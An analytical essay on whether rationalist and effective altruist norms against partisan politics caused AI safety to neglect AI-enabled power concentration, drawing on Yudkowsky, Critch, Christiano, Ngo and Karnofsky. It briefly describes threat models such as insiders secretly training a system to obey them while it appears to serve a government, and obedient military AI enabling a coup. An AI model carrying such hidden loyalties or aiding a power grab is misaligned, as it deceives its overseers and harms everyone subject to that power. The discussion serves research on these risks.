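# Did norms against partisan politics keep AI-enabled power concentration off the AI safety agenda?

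## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. Much of it developed within two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. For years their members worked mainly on the danger that an AI system would pursue its own goals and escape human control. They worked far less on the danger that owners of an obedient system would use it to take power nobody else could check. Both communities also had a habit of avoiding party politics, and people dispute whether that habit explains the gap.

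The gap shows in the priorities of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers and publicly ranks the world's problems. Its current guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, has three problems nearly tied at the top: loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. The organisation has ranked AI first since 2016, but *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) acknowledges that the profile behind that ranking mainly concerned AI systems whose goals clash with human interests. 80,000 Hours first published a profile on people using AI to concentrate power in April 2025. Rose Hadshar wrote the current version, *Extreme power concentration*, which dates from that December.

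An older entry on the site, about "stable totalitarianism", covered similar ideas. Still, the site did not publish a full profile of this risk until nine years after it gave AI its top ranking, even though the idea that a powerful tool serves whoever holds it is familiar.

### Power concentration and misalignment

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group of people using AI to gain large, unchecked power over everyone else. A dictator today needs large numbers of soldiers to stay loyal, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. 80,000 Hours points out that if AI systems made up most of the military, for example, one person could in theory control all of them.

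Large civilian projects also depend on persuading many people that the work is at least acceptable. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. A workforce of AI systems removes the need for persuasion, which has been a check on power that nobody had to design. Hadshar describes three routes from there to political control: seizing an institution, growing so rich that governments stop depending on their citizens' work and taxes, and eroding people's ability to see what is happening and organise against it.

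Researchers define AI-enabled power concentration differently. Hadshar defines the extreme case as a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future, so a coup in one country would be a step towards it but would not qualify by itself. Stead and Hobbs, whose 2026 definition *PowerBench* (2026) cites, divide extreme concentration into acquisition (somebody gains power), disempowerment (others lose theirs) and entrenchment (the arrangement becomes hard to undo). In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing her profile, Hadshar reports that some people worry only about one ruler or a few, while others include hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. She adds that some mostly fear the chief executive of an AI company and others a head of state.

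That last disagreement matters for a question about politics. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally before release, describes a corporate scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends. People can discuss that scenario at length without mentioning a political party, but a scenario about a sitting president is harder to keep clear of party argument, however carefully the author words it.

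Misalignment, the danger that occupied most of the field, is an AI system pursuing goals its makers and users did not intend. Misalignment and power concentration differ in whose goals prevail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that power can concentrate even when the technology behaves as its operators intend, so solving misalignment would leave power concentration unsolved. It might even make the problem worse, because people who distrust their AI systems have a reason not to attempt a coup with them. The paper also cautions that concentration alone does not amount to catastrophe, and that anyone who claims it does must explain how the influence turns harmful and why existing correctives fail.

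The two problems overlap, though. Suppose insiders at an AI company train a system to serve them in secret while it appears to serve the government that bought it. The system is misaligned with the government but obeys the insiders. An audit for hidden objectives could catch this system, as well as one that learned the wrong goal without anyone planting it. So some misalignment research was already useful against power concentration, even though it wasn't labeled that way, and it is too strong to say that the field did nothing.

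But reducing one risk could worsen the other. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a sole AI developer would feel less competitive pressure to skimp on safety, which could lower the risk of an AI takeover while giving one organisation enormous power. Someone who thought misalignment was the more likely disaster could therefore have accepted some concentration of power. Hadshar says some people reject the distinction between the two problems altogether, because they think most of the future's value is lost whether a human or an AI ends up in charge.

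### The communities, their money and their method

The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, an online forum founded to help people reason better. They were early to worry about AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, and its causes range from malaria to factory farming to AI. The largest grant adviser in EA is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Because funding is so concentrated, the worries of a few grantmakers and donors could plausibly shape a field as much as the norms of a forum with thousands of users.

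Effective altruists often choose between causes by ranking them on importance, tractability and neglectedness, known as the ITN framework. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, an explainer in a series of EA definitions, treats the framework as one of the movement's most distinctive features. The funder Coefficient Giving created it, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

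Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is how much better the world would be if the problem went away. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem that would disappear if the resources devoted to it doubled. Neglectedness depends on how few people and how little money already go to it. Neglectedness matters because returns diminish, as people take the best opportunities first and leave poorer ones for those who join later. One more researcher enlarges a field of ten by 10 per cent, but a field of ten thousand by only 0.01 per cent. Multiplying the three factors gives a rough estimate of the good that one more person or dollar would do.

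80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. A problem with ten full-time staff gets 10 for neglectedness, and a problem with ten thousand gets 4. The scores are less exact than they look, and 80,000 Hours gives two warnings that are directly relevant to politics.

Neglect is a good sign only if other people ignore the problem for bad reasons. Few institutes work on preventing the physical causes of ageing, for instance, partly because many scientists think it is very hard, which is a fair reason to stay away. A problem's score also depends on how the problem is defined. "Combating malaria" will score better than "global health" because it is an unusually promising part of global health, so a motivated person could raise or lower a problem's score by changing its definition.

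Whether work on power concentration looks neglected depends heavily on how the problem is defined. Governments, courts, universities and civil society already work on keeping power in check generally, so that field looks crowded. But 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on the narrower problem of a small group using AI to escape every check. The claim that "politics is crowded" is therefore hard to assess unless the speaker specifies the problem.

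### Three norms that pass for one

Both outsiders and insiders describe these communities as wary of politics, a description that covers at least three separate practices. "Partisan" means taking the side of a party or candidate, while "political" covers any question of who holds power or makes the rules. AI-enabled power concentration is political by definition, but a person can study it without being partisan.

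The rationalists' best-known norm is to keep political argument out of discussion, because people reason badly once they start defending a side. Its slogan, "politics is the mind-killer", comes from a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong. Such a rule affects what people talk about, and perhaps eventually what they think about.

A nonpartisan organisation, such as a charity or research group, endorses no political party but is still free to analyse power. It could publish a long study of AI-enabled coups and remain nonpartisan.

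Reputational caution is the habit of declining to fund or say something because of how outsiders would react. It need not concern politics. A cautious funder might reject a topic that offends no party but sounds like science fiction, then fund work that clearly favours one party because respectable people already support it.

A made-up case shows how the three norms differ in effect. Suppose a researcher wants to study how a sitting president could stay in office with the help of military AI systems trained to obey him personally. Forum users who follow the discussion rule may ask her to leave out the living politician or to drop the subject. A nonpartisan institute could publish her work as long as she applied the same analysis to presidents of either party. A funder might still refuse her, expecting newspapers to read the grant as an attack on the incumbent. If she instead proposed to test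 AI models for hidden loyalties, the forum, the institute and the funder would probably all accept the project, because it is technical and names nobody.

Norms against partisan politics might explain the lack of open argument about presidents and chief executives, but they do much less to explain the lack of technical work on AI-enabled power concentration.

### The explanations

There are three competing accounts of the gap. On the aversion account, people in these communities avoided power concentration because it was political, and a habit that began as a good rule for discussion left them with a blind spot. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a version of this account in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*. He writes that he found it much harder to interest thinkers in and around LessWrong in interactions among many powerful AI systems with different owners than to interest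 conscientious AI researchers outside those circles. He labels the post as personal experience, and much of the evidence on this question is similar testimony that participants posted on forums. Such testimony is good evidence of how things seemed to the writer but much weaker evidence of how common the pattern was.

Another possible explanation is that people saw the danger but chose not to publicize it, for fear of starting the contest they hoped to avoid. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity could give power-seekers ideas, and that if everyone believes everyone else is consolidating power, some may move first and cause "a scramble for power". For now it advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It also prefers the phrase "power concentration" as less provocative than "power grabs", which its own list used in June 2025. All of this dates from 2025, so it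 shows that the argument is current but not whether anyone acted on it in 2016.

According to the neglectedness account, effective altruists saw that politics already had plenty of people and money, and concluded that one more person would contribute more elsewhere. This explanation does not depend on a taboo or a secret.

80,000 Hours offers none of these when it explains the change to its list. It says that more issues came into view as AI advanced. That probably explains some of the delay, since fears about armies and workforces made of AI systems are easier to take seriously once such systems look feasible. But misalignment was just as speculative in 2016, and 80,000 Hours put it at the top anyway, so the state of the technology does not explain why misalignment got the attention and power concentration did not.

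The accounts can all be partly true. Different people may have had different reasons, and one person may have had several. One reason can also lead to another. If writers avoid a subject because it is political, there is little analysis of it, and a funder assessing it may find nothing promising to fund. A funder who fears bad headlines may also tell applicants that the field is crowded. That would be a rationalisation, meaning a respectable reason offered for a decision made on other grounds, and outsiders may be unable to tell it from an honest estimate.

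Showing that a norm existed also doesn't show that it had an effect. LessWrong could have discouraged political argument while its members ignored power concentration for an unrelated reason, such as expecting misaligned AI to kill everyone first. The case that the norm mattered would be stronger if similar people who did not share it paid more attention to power concentration, or if the communities also avoided other political subjects, including ones that scored well on the ITN framework. If people deliberately kept quiet in public, they should have discussed the subject in private, and someone from that period should be able to confirm this. If neglectedness decided the matter, there should be written estimates from before the decisions. Estimates that appear only after someone asks for a reason would be much weaker evidence.

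## The case that aversion to politics created a blind spot

The aversion account begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which he published on 18 February 2007, according to a later LessWrong repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer*. In it, he advised people who wanted to make a point about science or clear reasoning to keep current politics out of their examples wherever they could.

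Yudkowsky's explanation is evolutionary. Among our distant ancestors, he argues, a political quarrel could decide who gained allies and status and who died, and people arguing about the minimum wage today still react as though the stakes were that high. Once they have picked a side, they treat arguments as soldiers, defending every argument on their own side and attacking every argument on the other, because conceding a point feels like treachery. Yudkowsky thinks this happens even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work. He supports this with reasoning and examples but cites no experiments.

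One of the examples comes from AI research. A standard puzzle about conflicting rules is whether Richard Nixon was a pacifist, given that Quakers are pacifists, Republicans aren't, and he was both. Any two conflicting rules would have worked. Yudkowsky complains that choosing Nixon distracts students from the logic and may make Republican students feel unwelcome in the field.

The essay doesn't call for a ban on discussing politics. "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical," Yudkowsky writes, and he calls politics an important subject to which each person should apply their own reasoning. He suggests that writers with an inherently political point use an old case, such as Louis XVI during the French Revolution. If their topic is a current dispute, such as an attempt to ban evolution from schools, he says they should discuss it without blaming the entire Republican Party, because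 some readers may be Republicans who blame a few rogues.

By that standard, a LessWrong member could have written at length about how a president might use obedient military AI to stay in office, as long as the post made no gratuitous attacks on the president's party. The essay contains no advice to ignore AI-enabled power concentration.

Two of Yudkowsky's claims are harder to apply to AI-enabled power concentration, though. He says politics is a terrible domain for discussing rationality unless everyone in the discussion is already rational, and no forum meets that condition. He also says that, for the good of the community, writers should hold back the accusation against a whole party whether or not it is true. Leaving it out does little harm in a post about school curricula, but the identity of the likely culprit may be the main finding of a post about who is likely to seize power with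 AI.

### How the advice became a rule

The posts and comments that link to the essay, which are listed on its page, give a rough history of the slogan. Three of the posts are notices about how LessWrong runs: "About Less Wrong" from February 2009, a set of posting guidelines from September 2017, and a moderators' notice about election discussion from January 2020. The slogan also reached effective altruists. A 2019 outline for a semester-long EA course links to the essay.

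Members argue with the slogan in other titles on the list. They call "politics is the mind-killer" itself the mind-killer in a 2012 title, and ask whether it has been in one from 2019. In a 2024 title, they accept the slogan but suggest talking about politics anyway. Members would have had no need to argue like this with a tip about choosing neutral examples, so at least some readers had taken the slogan to mean that they should avoid politics.

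The LessWrong wiki's summary, which the 2011 repost reproduces, already leans that way. It reads "If you must talk about politics", then adds in brackets that this means for the purposes of teaching rationality, which a hurried reader could easily miss. The slogan also has its own wiki entry, *Politics Is The Mind-Killer* (by Dixon-Luinenburg, Yudkowsky and a user called "bogus"), which repeats the essay's opening as reference material.

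LessWrong's current rules limit how many people see political posts. Moderators don't promote news-driven posts to the front page, so mostly longtime readers see them. *LessWrong Political Prerequisites*, which introduces a sequence of posts to read before discussing politics on the site, asks members to "be extra careful and charitable when discussing politics". The site advises new users who came to weigh in on a current controversy to stick to other topics until they know its culture.

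The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, has a more detailed policy. Its stated reason is that "partisan political discussion tends to have a strong polarizing effect on public forums" and uses up a community's attention. The Forum doesn't ban posts for being political, but its homepage excludes posts that advocate for or against a candidate, posts that neutrally ask for opinions about one, and discussion of policies with only a tenuous link to the main EA causes. General methods for scoring any candidate can stay on the homepage, as can discussion of policy that bears directly on a core cause, such as a campaign to raise Canadian development aid. The moderators may make exceptions, for example if a "Destroy Human Civilization" party led the polls in a nuclear-armed country.

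The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, which the *Discussion norms* page dates to April 2022, repeats the policy. The policy was still in force on 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, when a member asked in *Politics and the EA Forum* why moderators were excluding political posts. JP Addison answered by quoting the policy. A user called lilly objected that plenty of other threads had polarised people and taken up their attention. Addison's reply scored 66 points and lilly's objection 33, so both had support.

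Under these rules, a post about how a chief executive might use AI to escape every check on their power would qualify for the EA Forum's homepage because AI is a core cause, but it would not qualify if it argued that a named candidate would do so.

Moderators applying the policy have to judge whether a post relates to a main EA cause, but the movement has no official list of them. A reader commenting on the policy suggested that the closest thing was 80,000 Hours' ranking, and worried that if the movement had overlooked an important political cause, the policy could help keep it overlooked. That worry fits power concentration fairly well, because 80,000 Hours had no full profile of it before 2025. Someone who wrote about dictatorship in general, with AI as one of several contributing factors, might have seemed off-topic. But the reader gave no case of this happening, and used the 2024 US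 election as an example rather than AI.

Evidence about attitudes, as opposed to rules, is mostly impressionistic. *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* quotes a newsletter column by Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, who wrote that most rank-and-file effective altruists he had met showed "an instinctive disdain or impatience with partisan politics". Matthews sympathized somewhat but thought they should reconsider, because Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the movement's biggest donors, were spending heavily to remove Donald Trump from office.

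Members who defend abstention don't always appeal to the maxim. Birnbaum (2024) argues for abstention in *EAs Shouldn’t Talk About (Most) Politics*, and one commenter called most of it almost trivially true, because popular political issues are hard to shift and aren't neglected, and because taking a side puts off people who might otherwise help with better causes. None of these reasons depends on the claim that politics damages people's reasoning. From outside, avoiding political subjects for practical reasons like these looks the same as observing a taboo.

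### Critch's argument

Andrew Critch wrote as an insider when he posted *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* on 1 June 2021, fourteen years after Yudkowsky's essay. According to his LessWrong biography, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found.

Critch's main subject is what he calls multi-principal, multi-agent dynamics, or "multi/multi". A principal is a person or organisation that an AI system acts for, and an agent is the AI system. Multi/multi questions concern a world with many owners and many systems. They include how rival companies' systems bargain, whether competition pushes everyone into recklessness, and who gets a say. This subject is broader than power grabs, but it can leave out some of them. A single owner with an army of obedient AI systems could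 carry out a coup, and researchers could study bargaining between AI systems for years without considering that case. Critch does extend his claim to "power dynamics more generally", so his post is evidence on AI-enabled power concentration, though it is mainly about a related subject.

He also labels nearly every part of the post with an "epistemic status", a LessWrong custom in which writers state how well grounded a claim is.

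| Part of the argument | Critch's label |
|---|---|
| People around LessWrong were harder to interest in multi/multi questions than outside AI researchers | Personal experience |
| Influential rationalists avoided the subject on purpose | Important considerations that rest on "somewhat-publicly verifiable facts/trends" |
| Questions about whose values AI would serve came to sound like distractions | Personal experience, probably common among readers |
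| The community became averse to thinking about politics | Observation and speculation |
| Some members struggle to think about topics that divide their friends | Personal experience |
| MIRI began with the problem of one AI system and one principal | Publicly verifiable facts |
| MIRI's supporters then defended that starting point too strongly | Speculation |
| People ignore problems until a solution looks plausible | Personal experience and reflection |

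By Critch's own account, the political part is therefore among the least certain. He agrees that the essay doesn't tell readers to avoid politics, but it opens with the claim that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about it. He argues that a reader who suspects this is true of her may stay away as a precaution. She then gets no practice at thinking or talking clearly about political questions, and the weakness she feared may get worse. If enough members do this, the community comes to select for people who dislike political argument or find it difficult.

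Every step is plausible, but Critch gives direct evidence for only a small part of the argument. He counts 32 posts that cite the essay and have at least 32 points each, which he calls a "LessWrong h-index" of 32. The count shows that the essay is famous but not what readers took from it, and it includes posts that dispute the slogan. The same calculation on the current list gives a figure in the mid-forties, so the essay's fame has kept growing while members argued over its message.

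His other evidence is that at least five people he respects in the community told him they find it hard to think about topics on which friends or colleagues disagree with them. This is secondhand testimony from a few people, and it concerns disagreement in general. It would carry more weight if he could say how many people outside the community have the same trouble, since quite possibly most do.

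Voting on the forum gives a rough check on the last step. If the community had selected strongly against politics, political posts should score badly. A February 2022 post about Russia's invasion of Ukraine has scored 174 points, and a November 2024 post that makes a conservative case for AI alignment has scored 208. The post in which Critch tells readers that they have a blind spot about power has scored 189. However, in June 2022 a user asked whether anyone could post about abortion policy "without getting super downvoted". All of these posts date from 2021 or later, so they can't show how members would have received them in 2010, but they suggest that by the 2020s the aversion was weaker than Critch's argument implies.

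### Causes that have nothing to do with party politics

MIRI's early choice of problem may explain more of the blind spot than the slogan does. Critch points to its 2015 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which started from a single AI system and a single principal. He thinks this was a sensible choice at the time, since mathematicians learn to begin with the simplest nontrivial example. But the simplification hides power concentration. If the problem is to make one system do what one principal wants, a system that helps its principal seize a country counts as a success. Researchers trained on that problem could miss the danger even if they had no distaste for politics.

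Critch's more speculative claim is that friends of MIRI defended this framing too strongly because they were also defending MIRI. In 2015, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng publicly compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Under such criticism, supporters focused on insisting that misalignment was possible at all, and put off the harder question of how people who disagree should share control of AI.

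Critch saw something similar in himself. As a graduate student between about 2010 and 2013, he would tell people that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and they would ask who gets to decide how safe it should be, or whose values it would serve. They almost never went on to suggest how everyone involved might solve the problem together. By his account, critics kept using the question to dismiss the danger, so he came to treat it as a way of changing the subject and developed what he calls an "immune response" to it. By 2015 he had decided that the question mattered, and other people worried about AI began reacting to him as he had reacted to others. His experience bears more directly on the gap than the mind-killer maxim does, because "Whose values?" is very nearly the question of power concentration.

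His last cause is the habit of ignoring a problem, and sometimes denying that it exists, until somebody can see how to solve it. For years, people asked MIRI what a solution to misalignment would look like and, when they got no answer, concluded that misalignment wasn't a real problem. Critch thinks cooperation between AI systems was neglected for the same reason until researchers began to pose well-defined questions, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* did in 2020.

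This explanation has an obvious weakness. The rationalists took up misalignment when it had no visible solution, and they complained about outsiders who dismissed it for that reason. If they then neglected AI-enabled power concentration because it had no visible solution, they were applying a test they had rejected for misalignment. That could have happened, but something else would have to explain the double standard, and aversion to politics is one candidate.

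Critch also cites evidence against his thesis. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky tried to get the community thinking about how many people's separate choices can produce a bad result, and MIRI published technical work on how agents can reason about one another. Critch regrets that the technical work probably had little effect on the wider discussion.

### Doing politics and analysing it

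Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the most substantial objection in the comments. He thought Critch had merged two activities. One is studying how conflict works and how it affects everyone's chances of achieving shared goals. The other is thinking about how to shift the balance of power and choosing actions accordingly. Christiano argued that his colleagues do a lot of the first and unusually little of the second, and that the causes Critch named mostly explain the shortage of work on shifting power. The mind-killer slogan, he wrote, is "mostly levied against doing politics, not thinking about politics".

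He estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, concerned several AI systems interacting, and that the share of such work in the EA and rationalist communities was perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. He said he wasn't sure of the second figure, and nobody in the thread did a proper count. If it's even roughly right, it undercuts the claim that these communities ignored multi/multi questions more than other AI researchers did.

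Critch replied that he was describing the essay's effects, not the intentions behind it. He also proposed that the aversion spreads from a fear of manipulation. He separates understanding how power works, deciding what to do in light of that, and acting on that decision. In his view, people who fear manipulation experience the action as an attempt to manipulate them and react with anxiety or disgust, and this reaction spreads backwards until they avoid the understanding as well. He thinks the same fear also has a healthy effect, because it draws people to careful reasoning. Christiano found the mechanism plausible as a reason why people avoid shifting power, but a stretch as a reason why they would avoid studying conflict. He allowed that people who dislike doing politics may also dislike discussing it, but said the argument still had a missing link.

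In his reply, Critch agreed that the community thinks about the future better than the average AI researcher does. But he was comparing it with the people most skilled at gaining and using power, because he expects them to shape what happens, and he thought the community tended to disdain their skills. He also said he was more confident that the weakness existed than he was of any particular explanation for it. This matters here because the aversion account is one such explanation.

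Christiano's distinction defends the community less well on power concentration than on bargaining between AI systems. Analysing an AI-enabled coup requires asking who would gain power, who would lose it and which decisions would determine the outcome. Under Christiano's definitions, thinking about those questions falls under shifting power, which he says his colleagues traditionally avoid. But almost everyone except the would-be ruler benefits from preventing a coup, so a researcher could have presented the subject as a common interest rather than a fight between factions. An aversion to doing politics could therefore have kept people away from the subject only if they saw it as a quarrel over who should rule.

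Other comments on the post give a small sample of how LessWrong readers reacted in 2021. One commenter thought the argument was decent but warned that the phrase "power dynamics" would "correctly cause a bunch of people to dismiss it". The commenter preferred "bargaining dynamics", arguing that "power" is too loose a concept for building a detailed model of how events unfold. This objection was about method rather than a dislike of parties. Another reader replied that power is partly circular, since people obey whoever they think others will obey, and that detailed models of individual actors handle this badly.

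Some readers gave explanations that didn't involve aversion to politics. One thought misalignment and the use of AI in a competitive world were both urgent, but worked on misalignment because he had "nothing intelligent to say" about the other. Another suggested that fewer people attempt problems with many parties because they are harder, and thought this explanation was sufficient. The same person still agreed with most of Critch's impression of an anti-politics bias, but thought readers could become receptive to multi/multi questions, since posts on voting theory, which is openly political, were popular on the site.

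One commenter searched LessWrong for "confidence-building measures", a standard arms-control term for steps that rival states take to reassure each other, such as agreed rules for naval encounters. The search found five mentions, of which two were the commenter's own earlier remarks, two were incidental, and one was a summary of an outside paper. For a forum that had spent more than a decade on the dangers of advanced AI, that is very little discussion of an established field that studies how to keep powerful rivals from disaster. The result doesn't show that the slogan caused the gap, since people who had never heard it might also have known nothing about arms control.

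### Ngo's case for sociopolitical thinking

By 2025 the complaint covered the whole field, not only one forum's habits. Richard Ngo is an independent researcher who, according to the podcast Manifold, previously worked on OpenAI's governance team. In March 2025 he published the transcript of a talk he gave at an effective altruism (EA) conference in Boston the year before. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) divides the history of EA and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out ideas. In the second, they founded organisations and raised money. In the third, which is the present one, their actions affect national politics through safety institutes, open letters and proposed laws.

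Ngo argues that each wave needs different skills. When a start-up founder takes a bold risk and fails, the damage is mostly limited to the company, but people who help write AI regulation can do enormous harm by succeeding at the wrong thing. He blames the environmental movement for blocking nuclear power and so making climate change worse. He fears that AI safety could backfire in the same way, for instance by centralising control over AI and so setting the stage for a takeover. To avoid this, he wants "sociopolitical thinking", meaning historically grounded attempts to identify the large forces that move societies. He says the community is happy to think about the long-term future of AI, but the next twenty years of politics "somehow doesn't feel as relevant".

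Ngo agrees with Critch that something is missing, but he attributes much of the gap to growth. Members had become good at what the earlier waves required, but the world had started to require something else. A movement with no norm against politics might have made the same mistake.

Ngo's talk suggests another way a blind spot could form. He says that people who picture AI risk as anarchy fear AI will put catastrophic weapons in too many hands, so they want central control. Those who picture it as concentration of power fear that a few officials or companies will control everyone else, so they want control spread out. He associates the anarchy picture with Democrats and East Coast elites, and the concentration picture with Republicans and parts of Silicon Valley. He guesses that most of his audience leans towards the anarchy picture and says he leans the other way.

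If that guess was right, the community had a political leaning it hadn't noticed. People who instinctively trust central control will tend to see a strong authority over AI as part of the solution, and they will be slow to ask what that authority might do. This account fits quite well with Critch's, since a community that avoids political argument has few chances to discover its own political assumptions.

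However, the support for Ngo's version is thin. He was guessing about the people in a room, and he told his listeners to take his more provocative claims at about 80 per cent strength. He also said that his larger theory of politics lay well outside his expertise. The link he draws between parties and fears is also shaky, since commenters on his post pointed out that the American left has long attacked big technology companies for holding too much unaccountable power.

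The reception of the talk offers some support for Yudkowsky's original advice. On LessWrong, where Ngo also posted the transcript, a reader called Raemon agreed with a lot of it but didn't find it a compelling case for its conclusion. On the EA Forum, the post had 98 points, while a comment on one of its examples had 133. Ngo had blamed regulation for Europe's slower economic growth, and the commenter answered that population growth explained most of the gap with America. Other commenters complained that he was pushing one side's politics. Ngo had wanted to persuade people to think harder about political forces, but much of the discussion was about his live political examples. A talk about Louis XVI might have kept more of the audience on the main point, although it would have been less useful to anyone deciding what to do about AI.

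An August 2025 post, *Politics is an EA blindspot*, blames the nonpartisan norm more directly. It argues that individual politicians are probably the most important single actors in AI governance, so a movement that won't discuss them in public works with a poor model of the US government. The post asks most members to recognise the norm's drawbacks and reduce them where they can, but not to give up "studious nonpartisanship".

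The same post reports that many prominent effective altruists think political issues may be a top priority, and that they discuss politics "somewhat behind closed doors". This is one participant's testimony, but if it's accurate, those people saw the subject in 2025 and kept their views on it private, so "blind spot" is the wrong term for them. Their privacy meant that nobody outside those discussions could correct them. A newcomer who learned about AI risk from the public forums could not have told their silence from a lack of interest.

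## The case that it was a deliberate choice

Some rationalists kept quiet on purpose long before the closed-door conversations of 2025. Critch's *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* attributes part of the gap to an aversion to politics and part to a deliberate choice. For a time, he writes, influential rationalists "intentionally avoided" discussing a world of many AI systems with many owners, and he sometimes did the same.

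By his account, they feared that if they wrote as though rival groups would compete over AI, heads of companies and governments might begin to worry about whose values the most powerful systems would serve. That worry could set those leaders against each other, in argument or in war. At the time, the Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name) produced a significant share of public discussion about the future of AI, so its writers had some reason to think their choice of subject mattered.

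Critch supports this with a message that Yudkowsky wrote in a semi-private group and let him share. Yudkowsky, whom TIME calls one of the founders of AI alignment, recalls a "vague sense of assumed common purpose" among people who thought about the problem before Elon Musk got involved. He calls this a fragile equilibrium that he had to defend every time "some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" ("Friendly AI" was his name for an advanced AI that does good.) He holds Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, at least partly responsible for destroying it.

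Critch's testimony is fairly credible because he admits taking part. But he wanted more attention for the subject. His LessWrong profile lists reducing races between companies and nations among his research interests. He also names only Yudkowsky and doesn't say when the avoidance began or ended.

Christiano disputed what the message proves, reading it as a complaint that Musk had acted to change which group would get power, not about people who analyse such contests. That reading fits the part about Musk but not the part about the wise fool, who had only asked a question. Yudkowsky remembers resisting the question itself, which is the central one about AI-enabled power concentration.

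### An AI that nobody needs to fight over

Yudkowsky had publicly answered the question "Friendly to who?" many years earlier. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed that the first superintelligent AI should serve what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it's in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. The AI would make the same kind of inference about everybody, over much harder questions, and act where the results strongly agree. It would give objections more weight than requests, so it would be easier to stop the AI from doing something than to get it to act.

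One of the aims he lists is to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. If an AI will serve the values of whoever builds it, every faction has a reason to build it first and to stop the others. A faction gains much less by winning if the AI will start from everyone's wishes no matter who builds it.

Yudkowsky tests this on an especially unpromising case, an imagined team of al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled, cautious and afraid of making a mistake that would ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. At most, they could persuade him to look beyond his present opinions and include the whole world, so they should do the same. Yudkowsky applies a similar rule to anyone who advises him. People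 may not ask him to hand them the world, because he will delete their names from the advice before he reads it.

The argument works only on builders who are willing to be fair. Yudkowsky uses the name Dennis for a man who thinks he ought to own the world outright. He tells the reader to exclude all AI projects run by Dennises before asking whether the rest would have anything to fight over, and even then he says he doesn't know. Yet a Dennis with a working AI is the danger of AI-enabled power concentration. The proposal gives well-meaning rivals a reason to stop competing, but does nothing to keep a Dennis from winning.

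Yudkowsky left Dennis aside partly because he thought the technical problem came first. He argued that a designer's wishes make no difference until somebody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal. He compared people who debate the AI's goals to would-be revolutionaries who sit in cafes writing constitutions. In his view, an AI built by terrorists would destroy everything, but so would one built by well-intentioned researchers with venture capital, and the researchers were far more likely to build one first.

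This was a reason to postpone the question of control that was unrelated to secrecy. It was a strong reason in 2004, but it weakens as developers get better at making systems do what they want. Yudkowsky also concedes that a project can fail just as easily at the last step, choosing what the AI should do, as at the first.

Strategy and aversion to politics are hard to separate in the essay. In the passage about avoiding a fight, Yudkowsky warns that worrying about terrorists gives people an excuse to go back to "screaming about politics". He attributes the appeal of political argument to human evolution in small tribes, as he did again nearly three years later in the mind-killer essay. In 2004 he already saw such argument as both a danger to the project and a weakness in the people arguing, so readers who accepted his view would have had both reasons to avoid it.

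Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete in its own text and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He kept it, but *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his LessWrong reference page last updated in 2023, presents it as something to do with a very advanced AI if its builders are "extremely confident" that they can align it on complicated targets. So the rationalists had an answer to "Friendly to who?", but it depended on an ability to align AI that nobody yet had.

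### Competition and caution

In September 2021, a few months after Critch's post, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky expressed the fear of a fight in more general terms. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky 2021), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined an AI that automates science and sets off an explosion of new technology, then contrasted two ways of thinking about how to prepare.

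The same action can look vital in the "competition" frame and harmful in the "caution" frame. In the competition frame, what matters most is who develops advanced AI first, so someone might try to speed up AI in a less authoritarian country or support a company whose leaders seem wise. In the caution frame, the worst outcomes come from haste, so the priority is to build trust between major powers, discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and gain time.

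Karnofsky worried that people would overrate competition. In his view, they find it more exciting to help good guys beat bad guys than to help everyone avoid a bad outcome that no villain caused. They are also likely to be too sure who the good guys are, and speeding up a favoured company can be lucrative. Misalignment is less frightening because it sounds like science fiction. He feared that too much attention to competition would lead people to play down misalignment and rush to deploy unsafe systems.

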